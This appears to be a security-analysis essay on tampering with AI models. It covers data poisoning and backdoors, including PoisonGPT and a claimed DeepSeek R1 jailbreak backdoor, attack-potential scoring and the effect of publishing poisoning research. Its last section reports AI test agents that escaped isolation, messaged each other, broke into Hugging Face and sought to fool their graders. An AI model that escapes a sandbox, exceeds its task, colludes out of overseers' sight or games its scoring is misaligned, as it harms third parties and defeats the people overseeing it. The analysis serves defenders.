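One case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users sent it many abusive messages until it began to abuse other people. Microsoft shut it down within a day. In the other case, someone submitted many altered versions of one ransomware program to a platform where people share suspicious files for analysis. Some of the versions could not run, but security products still classified them as that ransomware.

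Both are real attacks through data that outsiders could supply, so the label is justified. But they are very different from the sleeper agent or the coding assistant in Banerjee's scenario. Tay's misbehaviour was public within hours, and nobody had to hide it from a developer or preserve it through further training. These cases confirm that attackers will corrupt data when they can reach it, but not that anyone has used poisoned data to plant a chosen, hidden behaviour in a modern language model.

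### PoisonGPT

The best-known case study of altered weights is PoisonGPT, a demonstration from July 2023. Mithril Security, a French start-up, used a published method for editing individual facts in a model to change the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. Its other answers stayed much the same, and its score on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

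Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face from an account whose name differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. Hugging Face disabled the copy after Mithril revealed what it had done.

This fits MITRE's definition of Demonstrated well, since researchers carried out the attack with a real model on a real distribution site, without malicious intent. It was more realistic than most laboratory studies in one respect, because the team put the altered model where strangers could download it. But a victim would have had to mistake the account hosting it for EleutherAI's. Mithril did not show that any company had built a product on the model, that the false fact would last through fine-tuning, or that anyone could profit from it.

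PoisonGPT is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-J-6B was already a small and dated model in 2023, and changing one fact is much simpler than giving a model a disposition to deceive. The distribution method is less dated. In July 2026 MITRE expanded its entry on masquerading, which is marked Realized, to warn that outsiders can take over a trusted name on a model-sharing site after its owner deletes or changes it. Software that still refers to the old name may then download the outsider's model.

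### Did planted text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

An attack on a commercial language model through public data would be much stronger evidence than either Tay or PoisonGPT. Banerjee and Aarne count Pliny the Liberator's reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1 as such an attack, and argue from it that a state could do far more than this one person did. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) published by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for generative AI.

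The post's only evidence is a prompt instructing R1 to research what Pliny writes about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. According to the post, R1 then dropped its safeguards even though it had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the jailbreak in training, from a repository where Pliny had collected jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

They also point to a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI. He suggested that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, and Figueroa announced the R1 result at the end of January 2025. The timing fits, but Romano based his estimate on how often developers retrain their models, so it would fit almost any model released around then.

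The lack of an internet connection does rule out one explanation, that R1 had just looked up Pliny's instructions. It leaves several others:

- The prompt may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. It tells the model to behave as if it were free of restrictions, and a model with weak safeguards might have obeyed whatever name the prompt contained.
- R1 may have learned about Pliny from social media or news articles and never seen the repository.
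- R1 may have trained on the repository without anyone having meant to poison it. People publish jailbreaks so that others can use them, and the post does not state that Pliny put the text there to influence future models.

If the first explanation is right, nobody tampered with R1, because the prompt would have worked without any change to the training data. If the second or third is right, the case was an accident. Both are plausible because a similar accident happened with Grok 4.

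Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no test that would distinguish between these explanations. They could have replaced Pliny's name with an invented one, or tried the same wording on a model trained before the repository existed. They write that the prompt worked on R1 only in near-verbatim form, but report no results for other versions and no success rate. The "confirmation" the post cites is Figueroa's own message on X, which includes no statement from DeepSeek about the training data. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so outsiders could still run the test with an invented name.

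The post is less certain in places than in its conclusion. At one point it describes the models as "trained on or partially informed by" the repository, which is a much weaker claim than saying they contain a backdoor. Public writing about jailbreaks may have made R1 easier to jailbreak, but the evidence does not establish that somebody planted a backdoor in it, so the case cannot show that a lone attacker can plant one. Banerjee and Aarne's warning about states may still be right, but this case adds little support for it.

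### Using a catalogue to set priorities

An ATLAS entry on a technique records its description, the kinds of AI it applies to, its maturity and any references or related ATT&CK entry. It has no field for the money, time or skill the technique takes, or for its chance of success. A student and an intelligence agency that poison the same data set would appear under the same technique. The case studies sometimes report the damage. MITRE mentions one in which an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of over $77 million. But the losses don't show how much money, time and skill the attackers needed, which a defender has to know to judge who could repeat the attack.

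MITRE never intended ATLAS to rank attackers, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. Its fact sheet lists the purposes of ATLAS as informing analysts and developers about realistic threats, supporting threat assessments and mock attacks, understanding how adversaries behave and how to stop them, and reporting new attacks. A common vocabulary serves these purposes without any estimate of cost. Nevo and colleagues, who wanted to compare attackers, chose not to build their framework on ATLAS.

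This reply works for the catalogue as a whole but less well for the maturity labels. Cunningham and Dotter present the new maturity filter as a way to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". To set priorities, a team needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, and a label based on past evidence supplies only part of that. A team that filtered for Realized techniques would see Embed Malware and Training Data Poisoning, but not Poison AI Model.

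That order of work may still be sensible for a small company that downloads open models, because malicious files are a known problem and scanning for them is cheap. The labels are a poorer guide to backdoors. Malware is often detected when it connects to an outside server or damages a system, whereas even an active backdoor may produce output that looks like an ordinary mistake. Poison AI Model could therefore remain labelled Demonstrated long after attackers first used it.

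## Scoring the effort of an attack, and what publication takes off the score

Attack potential is an estimate of the time, skill and equipment that an attack takes, which ATLAS entries do not include. It is part of the evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme under which laboratories test security products for certification. When evaluators find a way to break a product, they add up points for the effort involved. If the total is too low for the level of resistance the maker claims, the product fails.

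### Five factors and their points

| Factor | What evaluators rate | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill in the field | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
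| Window of opportunity | How much access to the product the attack needs | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: attack ruled out |
| Equipment | Hardware and software for the attack | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Information counts as restricted if the developer shares it with partners under a confidentiality agreement, and as critical if only a few individuals know it. Access counts as easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and as difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least 100 copies.

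An attack that scores 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The same labels apply to attackers. A product certified against Moderate attackers should withstand every attack that scores 19 or less.

These values come from the 2022 edition. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a new edition of the method, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May. Its foreword lists updated terminology and evaluation steps among the main changes and mentions no change to the points.

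The Common Criteria method describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), lists two projects to adapt the method to AI. One of them, number 25959 in ISO's series *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, is a working draft of a points table for image recognition. Anyone scoring an attack on a language model still has to use the general table.

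The method assigns no points for motivation or luck, although both matter for tampering. Motivation is treated as part of attack potential but is considered hard to turn into a probability. When an attack relies on an unlikely event, such as a developer happening to collect a certain web page, evaluators can only depart from the calculated rating and explain why.

### A worked example

The method includes a sample calculation for a system that people unlock with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 4567 or 7654 are forbidden. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves

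$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 - 14 = 5026$$

possible numbers, since there are seven rising and seven falling runs. An attacker will on average need half of these guesses, or 2,513. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures but resets its count every five minutes, so a careful attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. The attack takes about 42 hours.

That is between a day and a week, which scores 1. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals, so the other four factors score 0 and the total is 1.

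The published example has two small errors. It describes the access as "easy", which would add a point, and it places the result below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. Neither error affects the conclusion that almost anybody could carry out the attack.

### Pretraining poison before and after publication

Suppose an outsider wants to use text on the public web to give a commercial model the gibberish backdoor from Souly and colleagues' experiments. The outsider also wants to know beforehand how much text is enough. The scores below are illustrative estimates, and another evaluator could reasonably differ by several points.

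| Factor | Before publication | After publication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months of experiments: 17 | Up to two weeks to prepare and place the text: 2 | −15 |
| Expertise | An expert in training language models: 6 | Someone proficient enough to follow the paper: 3 | −3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Some idea of what the developer's filters reject: 3 | The same: 3 | 0 |
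| Window of opportunity | The text must stay online until the developer collects it, perhaps for months: 10 | The same: 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | A rented computing cluster: 4 | An ordinary computer: 0 | −4 |
| **Total** | **40, Beyond High** | **18, Moderate** | **−22** |

Publication mainly saves the attacker time, because the researchers have already done the experiments. Help from AI systems can also reduce the time and expertise needed. The estimate leaves out the months an attacker might spend waiting for the developer to collect the text, since waiting takes no effort. The required expertise falls only to proficient, because Souly and colleagues released no code. A ready-made tool could lower it to layman.

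Publication doesn't change the score for knowledge of the target. Before the paper, an attacker would have wanted to know the size of the training data, which developers often keep secret. The paper showed that the size hardly matters, so the attacker no longer needs to know it. But the attacker still has to get past the filters, and when an attack needs several kinds of knowledge, evaluators score only the most closely guarded kind.

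How much publication lowers the score also depends on how the scoring system divides the work. The general table combines finding an attack with carrying it out, but a version for smartcards scores the two separately. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, the smartcard scale gives at most 6 points for the time spent finding an attack and at most 10 for the time spent carrying it out. A published method mainly spares the attacker the work of finding the attack, so publication could take only a few points off for time on this scale, compared with 15 in the estimate above.

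The score of 40 before publication also depends on the attacker wanting to be sure the attack would work. An attacker willing to take a chance could have posted 250 documents without running any experiments, with about the same effort as today. From the publication, that attacker could learn that the chance of success was higher than it had seemed.

The score of 18 applies only to an attack that produces gibberish. An attacker who wanted a harmful behaviour to survive the developer's later training would probably need expert skill, computing power for tests, and sensitive information about that training. These requirements raise the total by 11 points to 29, which is again rated Beyond High.

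### The window of opportunity

The window of opportunity is the hardest factor to score and the one that publication affects least. Anyone can post text on the web at any time, and few people will notice, so an evaluator might call access unlimited and score the factor 0. The attack would then total 30 points before publication and 8 afterwards, when it would be rated Basic.

A web page gives an attacker access to the model only if the developer collects the page, keeps it and trains on it. If the developer has already finished collecting text for that model, the window of opportunity is scored "none", which rules out the attack however much the attacker has read.

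Souly and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments, so their results cannot settle which of these readings is right. Their paper may even reduce the attacker's opportunity, since it gives developers who read it a reason to inspect small amounts of suspicious text that once seemed harmless.

### Adding points or requiring every condition

Because the score is a sum, easy factors can offset one that makes the attack impossible. An attack that takes an afternoon, ordinary equipment and no skill, but requires information known to only a few people, scores 11 points, or Enhanced-Basic, even though an outsider who cannot get that information cannot carry it out. An attack that takes more than six months but is otherwise effortless scores 19, even though any patient amateur could manage it.

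Adding the scores is defensible because attackers do trade one resource for another. Common Criteria notes that expertise or equipment can replace time, and a sum is a fair approximation for those factors. It works less well for access, and the method partly corrects for this by letting a window of opportunity rated "none" override the total, which no other factor can do.

The alternative is to require an attacker to meet every condition separately. If $r_i$ is what the attack requires on factor $i$, $a_i$ is what the attacker can supply, and $c$ is the attacker's overall capacity in points, the two rules are:

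$$\text{Adding:}\quad r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5 \le c$$

$$\text{Every condition:}\quad r_i \le a_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

For tampering, the conditions should be the five attack requirements, because the points table has no factor for survival or profit. Publishing the pretraining experiments supplied the know-how for a gibberish backdoor and reduced the resources needed, but left the other three requirements unresolved. Under the second rule, there is therefore no evidence, before or after publication, that an outsider could complete the attack.

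That answer is more accurate than a drop from 40 to 18 but less useful to a defender. An attack that lacks one condition looks the same as one that lacks four, and a company that waited for evidence of all five conditions would probably act too late.

Multiplying probabilities avoids both problems. If each $p$ is the chance of meeting a requirement once the attacker has met the earlier ones, the chance of a successful attack is

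$$P = p_{\text{know-how}} \times p_{\text{resources}} \times p_{\text{route}} \times p_{\text{survival}} \times p_{\text{profit}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker is certain to have the resources and that the chances for route, survival and profit are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If publication raises the chance of having the know-how from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of success rises fourfold, from 0.12 to 0.48 per cent, but is still small. If the route is closed, the chance of success is zero with or without publication. Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, so the formula is better for finding which number matters than for forecasting.

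Combinations of attacks cause a similar problem, and tampering usually involves such a combination. Several weaknesses may each look hard to exploit, even though exploiting one makes another easier. GlobalPlatform says in its slides on rating attacks that multi-part attacks are "not really considered".

### Attackers who use, find or create flaws

An older scale grades attackers by what they can do with a flaw. In the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a task force advising the US Department of Defense set out six tiers in three pairs:

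| Tiers | What the attackers do | Who they are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use known flaws | Beginners who run other people's code, and people who can write their own tools | Emails with malicious attachments |
| III and IV | Find new flaws | Skilled criminals, and larger organised teams working for criminals or states | Flame, a complex virus disclosed in 2012 |
| V and VI | Create flaws in products that would otherwise be secure | A few states with billions of dollars and years to spend | Soviet bugs hidden inside typewriters |

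The typewriter case closely resembles model tampering. Between 1976 and 1984, 16 altered IBM typewriters reached American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad and transmitted nearly everything staff typed on them. The United States found out only because another country's intelligence service tipped it off, and about 25 engineers then had to search for the change with X-rays. The task force also described a modern equivalent, a hardware backdoor in which a doctored chip works normally in every test until a chosen input triggers it.

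All model tampering belongs in the top pair under this definition, because the attacker creates a flaw while the product is being made. But a person who tampers with a model by posting a few hundred documents on the web needs neither billions of dollars nor access to a factory. The scale is based on the assumption that creating a flaw is expensive, which may no longer be true for pretraining data.

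Publication partly explains the change. The Defense Science Board reported that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools once others have developed and exposed them, and that attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000. A published poisoning method likewise gives readers know-how they could not have produced themselves. Judged only by the know-how it requires, tampering through public text has moved from the top two tiers to roughly Tier II.

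Published poisoning methods are only partly comparable to known software flaws, however. A published software flaw already exists in every unpatched copy of the program, whereas someone who reads about a poisoning method still has to create the flaw, in a model they may be unable to reach. Tampering with private fine-tuning data or stored weights stays near the top of the scale whatever anyone publishes, because the attacker needs access. Poisoning through the web takes less effort mainly because developers collect text from strangers, as they did before the research appeared.

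Tampering would fall all the way to Tier I if somebody planted a backdoor in a popular model and the trigger became public, because anyone could then use the backdoor. Something close to this happened by accident with Grok 4.

### Scoring attacks on educational models

More recently, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, scored 50 attacks on language models that schools and universities use for tasks such as tutoring and grading. They used DREAD, a method that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They collected the attacks from a systematic review of the research, supplemented by sources such as ATLAS and the AI Incident Database.

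They rated four attacks as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection and multi-step jailbreaks. All four work through the text that a user types, and none changes the model's weights. The ranking makes sense for a university, where thousands of students can type prompts but few people could alter a model. Tampering may still be a serious threat to the company that trains the model.

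DREAD scores an attack's consequences (damage and affected users) as well as the effort it takes, so an attack can score high because it is easy, harmful, or both. The total helps a school decide what to fix first, but it is a poor guide to who could carry out an attack.

Zahid and colleagues chose DREAD partly because they regard its five criteria as independent of one another. Publication gives reason to doubt this, because a paper that describes a weakness and how to exploit it can raise discoverability, exploitability and reproducibility at once. The total may then count one event three times. Common Criteria, by contrast, states that its factors often depend on one another.

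They also sort attacks into three levels of complexity. An attack is highly complex if it takes either specialised skills or in-depth knowledge of the model, and of low complexity if it takes a single step, little expertise or no internal knowledge. Poisoning public web text by a specialised method that requires no knowledge of the model's internals fits both definitions.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

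All these scores measure what an attacker saves, but publication also helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain how to weigh the help to attackers against the help to defenders. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared misuse.

They mainly ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether attackers could use it without further skill and money. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many people will start working on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

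How much disclosure helps defenders varies greatly between fields. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so disclosure tends to favour defence. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. At the extreme, publishing a design for enriching uranium does not help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

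Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is less favourable to defenders than software security, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They set aside the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

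Two master's students who supported openness rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, since an attacker could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that rebuilding something from a paper is much easier than having the original idea, and that many attackers are less capable than the strongest one. Other supporters argued that publication lets defenders build detectors. But attackers can train their systems to avoid a detector, and some detectors are impractical, such as one that would have to monitor everybody's telephone calls.

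Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that another team will soon publish the same result, and should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is the weakest part of their case, because one team cannot bind the others. If one laboratory withholds a result and another publishes it, the first loses something for little gain in safety. But they are right that a paper's effects extend beyond its contents. They predicted that publishing a method without code would often prompt later work that made it easier to apply, as happened with pretraining poison when Hu and colleagues published their code.

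Their main argument about social habits applies only weakly to tampering. A limited number of developers control the vulnerable training processes, and each can change how it selects and checks data. In this respect tampering is closer to software security, but the remedy is slower because a developer who finds a backdoor may have to retrain the model, and nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

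Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that large technology companies may well discover a weakness themselves, and would then learn little from its publication. This is plausible for poisoning, since Anthropic helped run the study. Smaller developers gain more from publication, because few could afford 72 training runs.

The finding about 250 documents probably helped defenders more than attackers. It corrected the belief that size alone protected large models, and it gave attackers no new way to get documents into a training set. The later code is harder to judge, because it saves attackers work on a backdoor that would be useful to them.

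### Small, large and state attackers

The attackers who gain most from a publication are those able to apply a method but unable to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". In terms of attack potential, it consists of attackers whose capacity lies between the two scores:

$$18 \le c < 40$$

An attacker who scores below 18 still cannot carry out the attack, and one who scores 40 or above could have done so without the paper. The range in between, where the paper makes the attack possible, also depends on what researchers release. An original idea helps highly capable attackers, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help those who cannot pay for training.

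Small attackers, such as a lone hobbyist, could not have run the experiments themselves and would learn the most from reading about them. Whether they can use that knowledge depends on the window of opportunity. The attack scores 18 if access to the training data is difficult, which puts it out of their reach. If posting on the web counts as unlimited access, it scores 8 and almost anyone could attempt it, though the published recipe would only produce a model that sometimes outputs gibberish. Working code for a harmful backdoor would help this group more than any number of further papers without code.

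Large attackers, such as organised criminal groups, fall in the middle of the zone. They can hire people who understand the research and rent computers to test it, but few would have spent six months finding out whether it worked. Publication removes the risk of wasting that time. Banerjee and Aarne still expect the pursuit of profit to lead such groups to prefer ransomware and theft. An industrial spy or a well-funded terrorist group may have other motives, so the same paper could matter more to them.

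States gain the least know-how from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe consider it quite possible that governments employ researchers who could do the work themselves, and a state can also recruit an employee or interfere with a supplier, which a hobbyist can't learn to do from a paper. But publication may help a state hide its role. The Defense Science Board noted that the most capable attackers use the simplest method that will work and hide among the many weaker attackers. Once a poisoning method is public, far more people could have built a backdoor that uses it, so investigators would find it harder to attribute the backdoor to a government.

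## Insiders, suppliers and AI agents: attackers the scales place badly

A scale that ranks attackers by their resources is a poor guide to what insiders, suppliers and AI agents could do to a model. A foreign state may spend months recruiting an employee who can change a developer's fine-tuning data, but the employee already has that access, as do some of the developer's suppliers. AI agents, which operate computers on their own, increasingly have similar access.

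### Why employees and crime syndicates share a level

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) acknowledges that OC3, which includes both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates, is the most varied of the five levels. RAND groups these attackers because a company must invest about the same amount to defend against each, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures against all of them.

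This makes sense for a company deciding how much to spend on protecting its weights. It helps less in judging who could tamper with a model, because the costs are those of preventing theft. Protecting fine-tuning data from an engineer who works with it may cost much more, or much less, than protecting it from a crime syndicate.

The feasibility scores also hide the difference, because RAND scores each method only for the attacker who is best at it. The score of 4 for bribing an employee presumably describes a syndicate or an industrial spy, since a disgruntled employee doesn't need to bribe anyone. The OC3 column therefore combines the strengths of several attackers, and no single attacker has all of them.

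Another difficulty is that the levels are cumulative. Since OC3 includes insiders, an OC4 operation should by definition have an insider's access, but a foreign agency has to recruit an employee or get an agent hired. RAND itself estimates that, against an average technology company, an OC4 operation has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing or persuading an employee and a 40 to 60 per cent chance of placing a trained agent.

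### Ranking attackers by resources and access

A single scale puts every pair of attackers in order. A partial order ranks one attacker above another only if it is at least as strong in every respect. For tampering, let $R$ be an attacker's resources, leaving access aside, and let $W$ be the set of places where the attacker can write. Attacker $a$ then ranks at least as high as attacker $b$ if

$$R_a \ge R_b \quad \text{and} \quad W_a \supseteq W_b$$

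The second condition means that $a$ can write everywhere that $b$ can.

Suppose an engineer prepares fine-tuning data at an AI company and has $1,000 to spend. A foreign agency is running an OC4 operation against the same company, with 100 people and $10 million, but has not yet gained access.

| Attacker | Resources | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | OC1 | Public web |
| Engineer | OC1 | Public web and fine-tuning data |
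| Foreign agency | OC4 | Public web |
| Foreign agency that has recruited the engineer | OC4 | Public web and fine-tuning data |

The engineer and the agency both rank above the hobbyist, but neither ranks above the other for every attack. RAND's scale would put the agency higher, which is right for an attack that involves breaking into several companies at once. But the engineer is better placed to add a few hundred examples to the fine-tuning data at short notice.

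A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne gives some idea of what access is worth. They consider a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text before pretraining. If $N$ poisoned documents must reach the model and the filter catches a share $d$ of them, an outsider has to publish

$$n = \frac{N}{1-d}$$

documents. For the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, this comes to 250,000. With a filter that catches 99 per cent, it comes to 25,000. An employee who can add text after the filter has run still needs only 250.

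These figures are rough. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents would be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the largest model in the experiments. They also assume that the filter misses documents at random, but a filter that caught one poisoned document might well catch others like it. Even so, an agency could easily afford to produce 250,000 documents, and the employee would not need them.

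The best argument for a single scale is that money can buy access. A patient state agency can often recruit an engineer at the company, and it then outranks every other attacker in the table. But recruitment takes time and may expose the operation. The company can also make it harder by screening staff and requiring a second person to approve changes, although neither measure would stop the agency from posting text on the web.

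A partial order leaves some pairs of attackers unranked, but a company with one security budget may still have to rank them. It can do this separately for each thing it wants to protect. The engineer ranks above the agency for the fine-tuning data, and probably below it for the servers.

### States, insiders, AI agents and terrorists

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker by motive, ability, access and what happens to them if caught, rather than using a single scale of capability. They then judge how likely each kind is to act.

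| Attacker | Motive | Access | Consequences if caught | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Break-ins, recruited staff, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, sanctions | Most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct, through their jobs | Prosecution | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that emerged in training | Direct, through their work | Retraining or shutdown | Not yet able, but may be soon |
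| Terrorist groups | Political aims, military advantage | Public data | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

Banerjee and Aarne put states first because states have strong motives, large resources and a record of sabotage, such as attacks on nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. That record is good evidence of skill and willingness, but none of it involves altering an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think states are unlikely, for now, to tamper with models merely to make them perform worse, because AI is not yet central to developing weapons.

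Their judgement on insiders rests partly on the threat of prosecution as a deterrent. That threat might be weaker for an employee with a private grievance than for one recruited by a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne note that American law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. As far as they know, however, no court has decided whether the main computer crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

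They single out executives, who can override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive might want a model with a secret loyalty, a lasting disposition to serve one person's interests, although researchers dispute whether anyone could build such a model. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Volkswagen's is the closest, because its diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road, much as a backdoored model behaves well until its trigger appears.

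A rule that two people must approve every change can stop a lone engineer from tampering with a model, but an executive may be able to waive it. Few executives could alter a model themselves, though, so most would need help from staff who might refuse or tell others. Junior researchers work directly with data and weights, and their colleagues may not watch them closely.

Terrorist groups have small budgets and limited skills, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to attempt crude poisoning of public data. This is plausible, but anyone can post text on the web at little cost. Such a group would mostly lack the ability to find out whether the text would work.

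### Would criminals bother?

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list, but they consider one way to make money from tampering. If investment firms relied on a language model for advice, an attacker could bias it in favour of certain shares and buy them beforehand. But nobody could predict how far the advice would move prices, regulators look for unusual trades, and simpler crimes take less work.

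A recent case partly supports them. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that criminals put up a fake OpenAI page on the model-sharing site and used it to deliver data-stealing malware to 244,000 users. The number comes from a security news site and may be too high. If it is even roughly right, the criminals reached many people who download models, and they used that reach to steal data.

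The case also shows that criminals can already get people to download something that poses as a trusted developer's work. To carry out tampering, they would only need to alter a model convincingly and find a buyer, who might be a state that wanted to hide its involvement. Criminals belong below states on the list, but they should not be left off it.

### Suppliers with write access

Banerjee and Aarne also divide attacks by whether they require access inside the company. Poisoning fine-tuning data usually requires it, while poisoning pretraining data does not. The division is useful, but a single attack can combine inside access with outside steps. In their hypothetical attack on a coding assistant, Chinese officers steal employees' credentials to study the data filters before publishing the poisoned text outside the company.

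Data vendors such as Scale AI also blur the line between insiders and outsiders. They supply developers with examples and ratings for training. Their workers have no access to the developer's systems, but their ordinary job is to write fine-tuning data. A worker with only OC1 resources might be able to write to data that a foreign agency can't reach.

RAND's list of attack vectors includes vendors only as holders of information that a thief might want. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of purchased data and more research into how vendors could prove its integrity, for example with a record of everyone who has handled it. Such a record would expose a change made after the data was written, but would not help if the person who wrote an example meant harm from the start.

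Inspecting the data is not a reliable defence either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like. A dishonest vendor would still face other obstacles, because it may not know how the developer will mix its data with other data or what training will follow.

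Sites that host models are suppliers too. Anyone who controls such a site, or the account of a developer who publishes there, may be able to replace a model that many others download. A checksum published somewhere else would reveal the replacement, but only to people who check their download against it. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and gained extensive access.

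### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, running with reduced safeguards.

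Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, some of them after recognising that it was outside their task.

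Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

| What the agents reached | How a tamperer might have used it | What investigators reported |
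|---|---|---|
| 14 users' credentials, for accounts with write access to Hugging Face | To change those users' models or data sets | No evidence of altered public models or data sets |
| 41 of the production workers that process data sets, and full control of at least one machine | To interfere with what the site stores or serves | The same |
| Private source code: four repositories downloaded and one changed | To alter the site's own software | The change was never merged or released |
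| A store of software inside OpenAI's research environment | To run the agents' code on OpenAI's systems | The agents replaced a trusted item, but OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it |

The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. But the credentials may matter most for tampering, and their owners had left them exposed in a public data set, where a hobbyist could also have found them.

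The evidence that nobody altered a model is good but incomplete. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, data sets or Spaces, the applications it hosts. In the same statement, which Alger (2026) quotes at greater length in *Security Magazine*, the company said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. Verification is stronger evidence than a failure to find tampering, but the company claimed it only for the software. Hugging Face made the statement four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. OpenAI's later account of the intrusion describes no altered model either.

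By the definition used here, the breach was not model tampering. It was still a serious breach of integrity, and it showed that AI agents can find a way into a site where other people get models. The agents were not trying to plant a behaviour, so they did not test whether one would survive or benefit the attacker.

Something closer to tampering may have happened inside OpenAI. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages through a shared software service, and some used it to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the July breach had trained while this was possible. If agents that used the service did better in training, they would have been trained to use it more. Earlier agents would then have changed the conditions in which a later model learned, without anyone intending it. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

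METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on data the company supplied. They delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure was outside their scope. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the breach as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found.

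### AI agents as insiders

The July agents do not fit a single level on RAND's scale. They took days, like an OC1 attacker, but found and used previously unknown software flaws, which RAND considers likely only at OC3 and above. It is also unclear how to count them, because 700 copies of two models share strengths and blind spots and so are not equivalent to 700 experts. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders at OpenAI, where they had valid credentials for the software service they misused.

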